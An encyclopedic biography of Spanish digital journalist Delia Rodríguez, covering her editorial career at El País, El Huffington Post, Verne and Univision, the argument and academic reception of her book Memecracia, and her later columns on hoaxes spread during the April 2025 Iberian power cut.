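# Delia Rodríguez: Spanish digital journalist, editor and author of Memecracia

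## Education and editorial posts, from El País to Univision

Delia Rodríguez is a Spanish journalist, editor and author who has worked mainly in digital media. She wrote the blog Trending Topics for El País, Spain's largest newspaper. She also joined the launch team of the Spanish edition of The Huffington Post and founded Verne, El País's site for stories that people share. In October 2015 she moved to Univision Digital, the online division of a large Spanish-language media company in the United States. Her book *Memecracia*, on how contagious ideas spread, came out in 2013.

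She held these posts while Spanish newspapers were coming to depend on platforms for their readers, and some of the jobs would hardly have existed without that dependence. Platforms are services such as Facebook or X that host other people's material and use software to decide what each user sees. Viral content reaches a large audience because readers pass it on. Audience engagement is the newsroom work of finding readers and getting them to read, react and share.

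Rodríguez (2014) described how this change was affecting newspapers in *El periodista que ha escrito esto no tiene ni idea* ("The journalist who wrote this hasn't a clue"), an essay about reader comments. Her wider complaint was that social networks and link-sharing sites had been putting an end to the loyal reader. She wrote that someone who reaches a story through the front page is "your" reader, while someone who finds it on Facebook, Twitter or Menéame, the big Spanish link-sharing site, is only "a" reader and belongs to a different community. As the discussion moved to those services, newspapers and blogs were giving away one of their greatest assets. Later that year she was running a site for El País aimed at those readers.

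### Journalism degree, soitu.es and Trending Topics

Rodríguez, born in Logroño in 1978, has a journalism degree from the Universidad Complutense in Madrid. According to the author biography in Planeta de Libros' press sheet for *Memecracia* (2013), she had written about technology and the internet for nearly all the large Spanish media and had coordinated internet projects for public bodies such as the Instituto Cervantes, which promotes the Spanish language. Rodríguez has said she spent fifteen years writing online as a journalist and blogger, which puts her start in the late 1990s.

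At soitu.es, an online-only news site, she coordinated the section Vida Digital ("Digital Life"). She later made a living from what readers do with stories, and her recollections of soitu.es are mostly about its readers. Her friend Guillermo López managed the community of commenters: he read them, answered them, encouraged them and told them off. One commenter, who signed himself Ambrosius, did so well that his articles began to appear on the front page like any reporter's. After the site closed, Ambrosius set up the publishing house Libros del K.O. with López and another soitu.es journalist.

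*Conectados* (Rodríguez, Corcuera and Abril, 2010), a magazine feature published in April 2010, presented Facebook, Twitter, MySpace and the Spanish network Tuenti as a force that was completely changing how people dealt with neighbours, clients, colleagues and friends. Rodríguez wrote the main text, and Corcuera and Abril wrote the profiles. The introduction mentioned fears of addiction and lost privacy, then contrasted them with the more than 900 million people who had already joined.

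Two years later her writing about the same networks was much less welcoming. Her El País blog, Trending Topics, followed what was circulating online, and in March 2012 it covered *Kony 2012*, a small charity's film about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. By Rodríguez's account it was the most viral video in history up to then, and it brought in five million dollars of donations in 48 hours. Her post, "Así te ha manipulado el vídeo de Kony 2012" ("How the Kony 2012 video has manipulated you"), analyzed the techniques the charity had used to make a film that would spread.

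The post then went viral itself. Readers shared it tens of thousands of times and left hundreds of comments, many of them insults. One commenter hoped she would lose her job over it and never find another. She also received threats by email and on Twitter, and had rarely faced such vicious attacks in her years online. She has said that *Memecracia* grew out of this episode. She gave these figures from memory about a year and a half later.

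Also before the summer of 2012, Rodríguez launched the website of S Moda, the fashion magazine that El País produced with the publisher Condé Nast. The biography from her own publisher and the Spanish text of Univision's later announcement both credit her with launching the online version. The announcement's English text credits her with launching a "joint online fashion magazine", which could suggest that she started the magazine itself.

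### El Huffington Post

El Huffington Post, the Spanish edition of The Huffington Post, opened on Thursday 7 June 2012 in partnership with El País and its parent company, Prisa. Arianna Huffington had started the American site in 2005 as a mix of news and blogs. Williams (2012), in *'El Huffington Post' launches in Spain*, reported that the first Spanish home page mocked the government's handling of the economic crisis in the American site's irreverent style.

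When Huffington introduced the new site on The Huffington Post, she described a country with 24% unemployment, and 50% among people aged 16 to 24, and an audience with a lot to talk about. The site would report the news and give Spaniards a place to tell their own stories. Its bloggers on the first day included the head of the Socialist Party, a deputy secretary of the governing Popular Party, a protester from the 15M movement, a paediatrician and a hip-hop artist. Montserrat Domínguez, a radio and television journalist, was editorial director, and Guillermo Rodríguez, formerly of the daily Público, was editor-in-chief. Huffington then introduced Delia Rodríguez as "senior news editor".

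Later descriptions of her rank at El Huffington Post differ. In English, Univision called her "editor of El Huffington Post", which readers could take to mean that she ran it. Univision's Spanish version calls her "jefa de redacción". Her publisher's biography uses "redactora jefa", as does her byline from January 2014, which shows that she still held the job then. The Spanish titles refer to a senior newsroom editor who works under a director, which fits the order of names in Huffington's launch post. During the same period she contributed to La Ventana, a programme on the radio network Cadena SER.

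Rodríguez's essay on comments came out of this job, and in it she disagrees with her own company's policy. In the summer of 2013 Arianna Huffington announced that the American site would stop accepting anonymous comments. According to Rodríguez, the site was receiving 25,000 comments an hour and deleting three quarters of them, and its moderation software and some 40 moderators could not keep control. The remedy was to link every commenter's account to Facebook, where relatively few people hide their names.

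Rodríguez doubted that anonymity was to blame for uncivil comments. She cited a study by Arthur Santana of the University of Houston, which found that 53% of comments were uncivil at newspapers that allowed anonymity, against 29% at those that required real names or used Facebook's comment system. But she gave more weight to South Korea, where malicious comments fell by only 0.9% after a 2007 law required large websites to identify their users. The results may differ because newspapers that ask for names attract different readers, while the Korean law applied to people who were already commenting. Rodríguez also objected on political grounds, arguing that ending anonymity would end the free internet as people knew it. She thought newspapers might have to choose between siding with Facebook and Google and siding with their own users.

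Rodríguez listed a newspaper's options for handling reader comments in order of cost, from closing the comments altogether to having a team of editors select, edit and promote them as carefully as any other copy. She found the experiments at Quartz and Medium, in which readers could leave notes beside the text and the author decided which to show, very attractive.

Commenters at El Huffington Post had begun to organise without the staff. The journalists found a blog where some of the most loyal commenters were planning to meet in person. The group met in July 2013 at the Ateneo de Madrid, a cultural society, with a full programme of talks. It politely invited the journalists, and Rodríguez wrote that they felt rather like parents dropping in on a teenager's birthday party.

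### Verne

El País launched Verne, named after Jules Verne, in September 2014. Rodríguez founded the site and was its editor-in-chief ("directora" in Spanish). The fullest account of the site is Nieman Lab's *Journey to the center of the Internet* (2017), from the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard. Rodríguez told Nieman Lab that new directors at El País and Prisa were eager to try something new and had seen "a void to fill". Plenty of sites already relied on viral stories, many of them with little concern for the truth. This left room for a site that was just as fun but that readers could trust as much as the newspaper.

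The first team of five people worked on a different floor from the El País newsroom. They drew up new story formats on blackboards and tried them out. Rodríguez remembered that in their small newsroom they could publish an absurd video and laugh hard about it, and that "we felt safe".

Verne looked for stories that stirred emotion and so made people want to share them. It published first-person accounts, explainers, quizzes and videos made for social networks, but only a handful of stories a day. The staff found topics through informal conversation rather than a morning meeting, and voted on the best headlines. They also had a guide to good practice on headlines and formats, which they called the Bible, consulted daily and kept adding to. Nieman Lab described these habits in May 2017, when Lucía González, a member of the original team, was in charge. Its account is good evidence of how Verne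 worked by then, but somewhat weaker evidence of how it worked during Rodríguez's time there.

Verne's policy was to check its sources and information, make sure nobody was fooling it, and be honest with its audience. A site like Verne needs such a policy more than most because people may well share a story that stirs strong feelings before they wonder whether it is true. Nieman Lab saw this seriousness as the main difference between Verne and its imitators and rivals, but gave no figures for corrections or dropped stories.

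The figures for Verne come from different people and different years:

| Figure | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of 6 million unique users in a month | First six months after launch | Rodríguez, to Nieman Lab |
| Over 60% of traffic from social platforms, especially Facebook | May 2017 | Nieman Lab, with no named informant |
| Ten staff, two of them in Mexico | May 2017 | Nieman Lab |
| Profitable | May 2017 | El País, which gave no details |

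Unique-user counts generally register devices or browsers, so a person who reads on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. The figure of six million was also from Verne's best month, and the site declined to give a current number. The figure for the share of traffic from social platforms dates from after Rodríguez had left, but the share was probably high from the start, given how the site chose its stories. It meant that most visits depended on other companies' software. By 2017 Verne was planning to move into the messaging services WhatsApp and Telegram.

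David Alandete, then managing editor of El País, said that Verne covered subjects the paper traditionally would not and connected it with younger readers. He also credited the site with changing how El País thought about information and framed stories for social platforms. In the Spanish version of the article, *Viaje al centro de internet* (Marcaletti, 2017), he refers more narrowly to how the paper wrote its headlines ("cómo las titulamos"). Alandete was praising his own company's project, but there is at least one concrete example of its influence. After the terror attack in London in March 2017, El País ran its usual breaking-news updates and added a first-person account from a Spaniard who had witnessed the attack, a format it took from Verne.

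By then the Verne staff had moved in with the rest of the newsroom. The site had also opened a Mexican edition, which a timeline from El País dates to 2016, after Rodríguez's departure. Mari Luz Peinado, who oversaw the launch, trained the new staff in headlines, storytelling and distribution. The team found that stories about social justice, sexism and indigenous cultures did well in Mexico, while readers in Spain liked stories about the Spanish language, philosophy and the fortunes of Spaniards abroad.

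### Univision Digital

Rodríguez had been at Verne for just over a year when, on 23 October 2015, Univision (2015) announced her appointment as "deputy managing editor for Audience Engagement" (in Spanish, "subdirectora de Desarrollo de Audiencias", literally deputy director of audience development). She would report to Borja Echevarría, the vice president of digital, who had been digital editor of El País when El Huffington Post opened.

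Her job was to help set an editorial strategy that would increase engagement and sharing among Spanish speakers online in the United States, with material for several platforms. She had already looked for readers at Verne, a small site, but now this was her main task and covered a company's digital news.

When Univision hired her, it called her the foremost global expert on virality in Spanish-language journalism, and Isaac Lee, its president of news and digital, spoke of her "enormous success" in putting the subject into practice. These claims were publicity for a new recruit, and the company supported them with a list of her previous posts but no audience figures. The trade publication Media Moves reported her hiring with the same title and much the same list.

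In May 2017, some nineteen months after the announcement, she was still at Univision Digital. Nieman Lab gave her title that month as "managing editor of audience engagement", without the "deputy", which may reflect a promotion or a shortened title.

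## The argument and reception of Memecracia

Rodríguez published *Memecracia* while she was a senior editor at El Huffington Post. Its full title is *Memecracia. Los virales que nos gobiernan* ("Memecracy. The virals that govern us"), with a second subtitle, *Cómo las ideas contagiosas usan Internet para manipular a la gente* ("How contagious ideas use the internet to manipulate people"). Gestión 2000, an imprint of the Planeta group, published the 206-page book. Lázaro Echegaray Eizaguirre (2016) dates it to 2014 in a review of the same title for the journal *Estudios sobre el Mensaje Periodístico*, but the publisher's record at Planeta de Libros, the better authority for the first edition, lists 17 September 2013.

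Memecracia is Rodríguez's word for a society steered by the ideas that spread best. According to the publisher's summary, the ideas that win people's attention and guide their behaviour are "the most contagious", not the noblest, most useful or truest. Planeta gave the book the tagline "a manual for meme warriors" and promised to teach readers to recognise contagious ideas, defend themselves against them and even profit from them.

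### Dawkins and the meme

The British zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), shortening a Greek root for imitation so that it would sound like "gene". Most of the book concerns genes, which Dawkins treats as replicators, things that make copies of themselves. He called genes selfish only in the sense that those whose effects lead to more copies become common, regardless of how they affect anyone else. He then suggested that culture has replicators too. Tunes, slogans, fashions in clothes and religious beliefs pass from person to person by imitation. Some change along the way, and because people can remember and attend to only so much, some spread while others die out.

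Rodríguez builds on the point that a meme in this sense can succeed without being true or benefiting its carrier. Rowan (2015), in *Memes*, a short, combative book on internet culture, quotes her as writing that memes "are selfish and only seek to benefit themselves". She adds that they usually ally themselves with genes, much as parasites avoid killing their hosts.

Rodríguez defines "meme" more broadly than most people, who now use the word for a joke or captioned image that circulates online. She frames one chapter with a line from the satirical wiki Encyclopedia Dramatica, to the effect that in the real world a meme goes by its true name, "idea". By this definition, a headline, a campaign slogan and a charity's film can all be memes. Some criticism of the book comes from readers who had captioned images in mind.

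### How ideas compete

Rodríguez starts from the premise that people encounter more ideas than they can attend to, so ideas compete for attention in their minds. She describes the "economy of memes" as "the transfer to the real market of the bloody struggle waged inside us". Media companies, parties and advertisers compete for the same scarce attention, and their income or votes depend on how much of it they win. In *La nueva propaganda no es la vieja propaganda* (2024) ("The new propaganda is not the old propaganda"), an El País column that the Ecuadorian site Primicias reprinted, she wrote that whoever controls attention controls votes, consumption, power, money and the media.

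Feeling largely decides which ideas people pass on. Rodríguez cites Jonah Berger, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who followed the New York Times list of most-emailed articles for six months and concluded that people prefer to send things that are positive, moving, impressive and inspiring. Form matters as well, and Rodríguez advises meme makers to use the traditional story structure of set-up, rising action, climax and ending. Berger's work is decent evidence that emotion and sharing go together, but it covers only what the readers of one newspaper emailed, and its emphasis on positive content fits rather poorly with a book about manipulation. By 2024, Rodríguez's own list of contagious feelings began with outrage, followed by sadness and amusement.

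The internet speeds up this contest, since anyone can forward a story to hundreds of people with almost no effort. It also lets producers watch the results in real time, so an editor can see how a headline is doing and change it. Some research companies say they can predict which pieces will spread widely. They record the bodily reactions of test audiences, on the principle that the more a piece moves people, the more they share it.

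Rodríguez writes that two out of three YouTube videos have no viewers, and that YouTube acknowledged in 2011 that 30% of its videos generated 99% of its traffic. The second figure leaves 1% of the traffic for the other 70% of videos, so "hardly any viewers" would be more accurate than "no viewers". A producer who can even slightly improve a video's chances of being watched therefore has a lot to gain.

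Politicians and advertisers have long been learning, separately, how to make memes. Rodríguez thinks the deliberate production of memes has reached an unprecedented level, and finds it surprising, "almost a miracle", that people are not totally manipulated. In *La política de los memes*, a conference paper on political memes in Mexico, Juárez Morales (2021) draws on the book to say that planned memes are displacing spontaneous ones, but gives no count of either. The paper also quotes Rodríguez's remark that memes are "projections of what people want to see in them". This complicates the picture of manipulation somewhat, because a party or an advertiser then has to follow the public's wishes as well as lead them.

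Rodríguez writes at length about how digital newsrooms work, including how outlets agree to tie content to particular brands or ideologies. García Estévez (2015), in *Periodismo de memes*, quotes her as saying that the news media are turning into "media of emotion". On this account, they have put light, quick stories that pollute the supply of information ahead of quality and ethics.

García Estévez also counted. She went through the five Spanish newspaper sites with the most traffic for December 2014 and January 2015, looking for stories about memes or with memes in them:

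| Site | Stories |
|---|---|
| As (sport) | 18 |
| Marca (sport) | 11 |
| El Mundo | 5 |
| El País | 5 |
| ABC | 3 |

Forty-two stories in two months is a small total, and the two sports papers published 69% of them. This is weak evidence against Rodríguez because García Estévez counted only stories about captioned images and similar jokes. The count would have missed a report that an editor chose because it would anger people. None of the five El País stories is listed under Verne, so the count may also have missed much of El País's coverage of this kind.

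### Google's Doodles and the non-news item

Rodríguez uses the term *no-noticia*, or non-news, for an item that outlets publish only because it is popular or because competitors have published it. The book's best example is coverage of Google's Doodles, the decorated logos that the company puts on its search page to mark anniversaries. A web editor sees one and runs a short item about it. Editors elsewhere see the item, and see it again on that site's list of most-viewed stories. Each decides to run the story because everybody else seems to have it, and soon it is on several front pages, although nothing has happened except a change to Google's logo.

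She writes that the journalist knows something is wrong here but wonders what there is to lose by covering it. Any one editor has very little to lose. The item takes a few minutes to write, and the visits appear on the screen at once. Clicking a Doodle brings up search results on its subject, so a fresh article may catch some of that traffic. An editor who leaves the item out can lose those visits to a rival. Running it makes front pages more alike and perhaps makes readers trust them a little less, but that harm builds up over months, is shared by every outlet, and doesn't appear in traffic reports. Even an editor who despises the practice has reason to go along, so appeals to editors' taste are unlikely to change much.

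The item is also true, harmless and not very moving, and nobody has set out to manipulate anyone. The editors copy one another because they can see one another's figures. So the example supports Rodríguez's argument about imitation and measurement much better than her argument about emotion. Echegaray thinks the most popular search engine now has the role online that news agencies had for traditional newsrooms, which used to learn the day's stories from the agencies' wires. The comparison is a little too generous to Google, because news agencies employ journalists to judge what is news, while Google chooses its Doodles to decorate a search page.

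### The last chapter and the remedy

In her last chapter, Rodríguez describes a change from media that report reality to media that create it, which requires journalists to think about how people's minds work. The Doodle item is a minor example, since there is hardly an event until the first site covers it.

Rodríguez writes that it is possible to survive the memecracy and turn it into "a set of memes better for everyone". For the individual, this means reducing background noise and learning to recognise contagious ideas for what they are. Echegaray reads the collective part as society's task of deciding what should and should not become a meme.

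If the most contagious ideas win, as *Memecracia* argues, better ideas will win only when they are also more contagious, and good intentions will not make them so. Somebody has to produce true and useful things that people also want to share, which is roughly what Verne attempted a year later.

### Reception

When Univision hired Rodríguez in 2015, it said critics had acclaimed *Memecracia*, but it quoted none of them. The academic response was more mixed.

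Echegaray was the friendlier of the book's two main academic readers. He thought it helped ordinary users understand how newsrooms make viral material, and that it confirmed many people's suspicions about the political and commercial interests behind the small pieces that reach their phones. But he questioned whether merely spreading messages counts as journalism. In his view, memes never generate news. They come from stories the media have already published and add interpretation meant to increase their influence, while content about funny animals and children is simply entertainment.

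Rodríguez could accept much of this. She already concedes, with her term "non-news", that some of what newspapers publish is not journalism in any useful sense, and she objects that they publish it anyway. The claim that memes never generate news is harder to defend. García Estévez found many stories that existed only because football fans had been making jokes, and the *Kony 2012* film was itself the event that journalists, including Rodríguez, wrote about.

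Echegaray also questions how new viral content is. He sees no great difference in intention between it and the old ways of making news to influence society, though it is shorter and more direct. He thinks the changes are that the public does not know the purposes behind some of the content and that editors can now find out in real time how a story or headline is performing.

Echegaray is probably right about intention, but Rodríguez's argument doesn't depend on his being wrong. Her argument is about which ideas survive, and the speed of feedback strongly affects that. An editor who sees the figures for each headline within the hour can drop the losers and imitate the winners several times a day, whereas one who learns a month later that a front page sold badly can draw only a vague lesson. The change that Echegaray concedes in passing may therefore be enough to support most of her argument.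 In her 2024 column, Rodríguez called it a simplifying trap to say that propaganda has always existed. She argued that healthy, independent media have lost the business model that let them act as a firebreak, and that social networks are not subject to the old rules against falsehood. These claims describe Spain and the world in 2024, and she could not have made all of them as confidently in 2013.

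His remaining doubt is about the remedy. He sees no reason to expect a society that was unable or unwilling to demand good journalism from newspapers and television to demand it now, especially when the content is funny. The book offers less of an answer to this objection. Rodríguez asserts that a better set of memes is possible, but she also describes readers as responding to feeling and having little attention to spare, which gives grounds for pessimism. The early audience for Verne suggests that many people will read careful viral stories when somebody offers them, but it does not show that they would miss such stories if nobody did.

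Rowan is much harsher, and he objects to the underlying theory. Memetics, the school of thought that grew out of Dawkins's idea, treats memes as closed units that travel from brain to brain, but nobody has ever isolated one. It also reduces people to carriers. He accuses Rodríguez of copying Dawkins and of portraying newspaper readers as puppets, infected by ideas that journalists invented to catch their interest. His main evidence is the *memoide*, a person whose behaviour is wholly directed by a meme, and he says she cannot give a single example of one.

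Rowan counters this with research on audiences. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that viewers negotiate the meaning of what they watch, reinterpret it and sometimes subvert it. Ien Ang read letters from viewers of the television series *Dallas* and found them reworking its stereotypes; some gay viewers had made an icon of its villain, J.R. Rowan says newspaper readers likewise compare reports, interpret them and sometimes expose their faults. In his view, memes are made collectively by many people, not by newsrooms.

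Rowan is wrong to say that memetics makes memes unalterable. Dawkins's theory requires them to vary, because selection cannot happen without variation. Memetics has nearly the opposite problem, since if every person who passes on an idea changes it a good deal, it becomes hard to say what has survived. Rowan also credits Rodríguez with creating the memoide, but Dawkins had already discussed "memeoids" in the notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and he took the word from the American writer Keith Henson.

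The disagreement over newsrooms is partly about terminology. Later in his book, Rowan distinguishes memes, which are open and which people alter as they share them, from virals, which large media groups and advertisers usually make with care and which circulate unchanged. He writes that virals rest on a framework of manipulation techniques, and he uses Rodríguez's material on Berger and YouTube to explain how they work. Most of what Rodríguez calls deliberate memes are virals in Rowan's terms, and the two largely agree about them.

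Rowan's point about readers still holds. Rodríguez thought it almost miraculous that people were not already totally manipulated, given how much effort was going into it. Rowan's ordinary explanation is that readers argue with what they are given, make fun of it and ignore most of it.

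## Later writing on platforms, disinformation and generative AI

Rodríguez worked at Univision until at least May 2017. By 2024 she was back at El País as a columnist, writing about how false and manipulative material spreads. The news site elDiario.es also has an author page for a Delia Rodríguez, but the name is common in Spain, so the page may belong to a different journalist.

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. A hoax, *bulo* in Spanish, is a single false story, whether or not the people sharing it intend to deceive. A worried relative may forward a hoax by honest mistake, even if its inventor posted it as disinformation.

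After her 2024 column on propaganda, Rodríguez wrote about what happened to rumours during a 2025 power cut that kept many people in Spain and Portugal off social networks for hours.

### Spoken and digital rumour

The power failed across the Iberian Peninsula at 12.33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, and full service did not return until late the next morning. Mobile networks and internet connections failed too. According to Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, many people could get news only from traditional radio stations.

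El País published Rodríguez's column "Apagón desinformativo: ni luz ni bulos" ("Disinformation blackout: no power and no hoaxes") on 1 May. *De los memes a los 'deepfakes'* (2025), Raúl Magallón's article in the magazine *Cuadernos de Periodistas*, quotes her contrast between traditional and digital rumour. "We are very well equipped against traditional rumour", she wrote, and people give informal talk the relative value it deserves. She called digital rumour "another matter", uncontrollable and easier for interested parties to manipulate.

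The contrast makes sense because a rumour heard in person gives more clues to its source than a post on a phone. Someone who hears from a neighbour that Russia has cut the power can ask how the neighbour found out, and will probably treat the story as a guess if it came from a man in the bakery queue. A post may carry a broadcaster's logo, its author may be unknown or invented, and the thousandth copy looks the same as the first.

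Magallón, who teaches communication at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, largely agrees with her. He thinks face-to-face conversation was fundamental in reducing uncertainty and fear during the blackout, and also eased the need for constant updates. He believes disinformation circulated, but within limits. He offers no survey or count to support this.

"Very well equipped" is still too strong as a general rule. In Orléans in 1969, a rumour that Jewish shopkeepers were abducting women from their fitting rooms spread largely by word of mouth. It brought hostile crowds to the shops, although no woman had gone missing. People may be much better at discounting rumours about the cause of a power cut than rumours about neighbours they already distrust.

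### Hoaxes during the blackout

The headline, which an editor may have written, is the hardest part of the column to defend. Evidence against it comes from Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* (2025), which the European Digital Media Observatory republished. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, found the first hoax 23 minutes after the power failed, and others followed over the next two days:

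| Date and Spanish time | False claim | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April, 12:56 | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had blamed a Russian cyberattack | A Portuguese Facebook post imitating a CNN article |
| 28 April, 16:01 | Portugal's grid operator, REN, had blamed strange atmospheric conditions | CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, then Western news sites |
| 28 April | A video showed workers celebrating the demolition of a nuclear plant | Posts in Spanish attacking European green policies |
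| 29 April | A satellite image showed the whole peninsula in darkness | Catalan and Belgian pages of Pravda, a Russian propaganda network |
| 29 April, at night | EU sanctions on Russia had caused the blackout | Telegram posts imitating The Independent and France 24 |

The atmospheric story had two versions, a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" and an "induced atmospheric vibration". CGTN published both at 16:01. Sky News published the first version at 16:03, followed by the BBC at 16:07 and CNN Portugal at 16:08. CNN Portugal cited an alert from the news agency Reuters, which later told the Catalan fact-checker Verificat that it had deleted the alert. REN denied making either statement, and Spain's weather agency had recorded no unusual phenomenon before the blackout.

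Journalists did much of the spreading here, which doesn't fit easily into a contrast between spoken and digital rumour. The story looked credible because it came from well-known newsrooms, several of which ran it within minutes. They may have been copying one another, as editors did with the Google Doodles in *Memecracia*, or all relying on the same alert. Either way, the media failed to act as what Rodríguez in 2024 called a firebreak when people most needed one. This fits her view that the media had grown weaker, though haste during a huge breaking story could also explain it.

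COPE, one of Spain's main radio networks, was among the outlets that published the "vibration" version. Maldita.es does not say whether COPE also broadcast it. If it did, listeners without internet would have heard the hoax on the radio, the only medium they had left.

Her description of digital rumour as uncontrollable holds up much better. Both the European Commission and CNN Portugal disowned the von der Leyen story, but it kept circulating in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Indonesian. CNN Portugal and The Guardian corrected their articles about the atmosphere, but readers had already been sharing screenshots of the coverage, and the corrections could not change those. As of 7 May, the BBC and Sky News had not corrected their articles.

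The evidence also supports her point about manipulation. The imitations of The Independent and France 24 belonged to Operation Matryoshka, a campaign attributed to Russia. Its operators forge items from known media, post them, and then ask journalists and fact-checkers to verify them, which uses up their time and may bring the forgeries more attention. Pravda's English and Spanish pages then picked up the blackout forgeries. Nobody could do this by word of mouth, because it depends on copying a newspaper's appearance exactly.

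Not every hoax in the table was disinformation in the strict sense. People invented von der Leyen's statement and forged the page from The Independent, but the atmospheric story may have begun as a mistake, and the BBC had no evident reason to deceive anyone. Maldita.es calls them all "disinformation", which makes the day look somewhat more like a coordinated attack than the evidence shows.

Magallón puts the turning point later, writing that ideological disinformation circulated more intensely from the third day, as it had after the Valencia floods of October 2024. If 28 April counts as the first day, the third was 30 April, the day before El País published Rodríguez's column, so the calm she described may already have been ending.

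But ideological material was online well before then. The video said to show a nuclear plant spread on the day of the blackout, but it showed the 2022 demolition of a coal-fired power station in León. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How not to talk about a blackout* also describes people blaming renewable energy within hours. Experts found only months later that a voltage surge had triggered the collapse, so until then nobody could refute a false explanation with the correct one.

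These accounts are compatible if Magallón means only that the volume rose on the third day, but he gives no figures, and the available data are a poor substitute. Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD, 2025) charted online conversation about the outage, mainly on X. Its searches found only posts that named Spain, Portugal or Iberia. People without power in Madrid had little reason to name the country, so the chart probably undercounts posts in Spanish and Portuguese. It also doesn't separate true posts from false ones.

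The blackout may have delayed many people's exposure to hoaxes more than it prevented it. Much of the material that Maldita.es collected was circulating abroad, in languages such as German, Italian and Arabic, among people whose phones still worked. Spaniards and Portuguese could see it once they reconnected, which may partly explain why Magallón saw an increase on the third day. If so, "no hoaxes" describes the afternoon people spent around a radio better than it describes the week.

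Her claim about spoken rumour is harder to test, because fact-checkers collect posts and hardly anyone wrote down what people were telling each other in the street. Some people may have read the story about the Russian cyberattack before their connection failed and then repeated it.

### Generative AI

The quoted passages from Rodríguez's columns do not discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request), so they give no basis for attributing to her any view on AI risk or regulation.

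Magallón's article is mostly about deepfakes, highly realistic fake video or audio made with AI, and he cites Rodríguez only on rumour. He argues that with AI it matters less whether the things people share are false than whether they support a political story. One of his examples is an AI-made picture of Donald Trump dressed as the pope, which the White House posted five days after the blackout. Few people can have mistaken it for a photograph, so it is much closer to a meme in Rodríguez's broad sense than to disinformation.

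Maldita.es does not mention generative AI in its account of the blackout. The hoaxes it describes include an old video with a new caption and an invented quotation attributed to a broadcaster, and people made both kinds long before generative AI existed.
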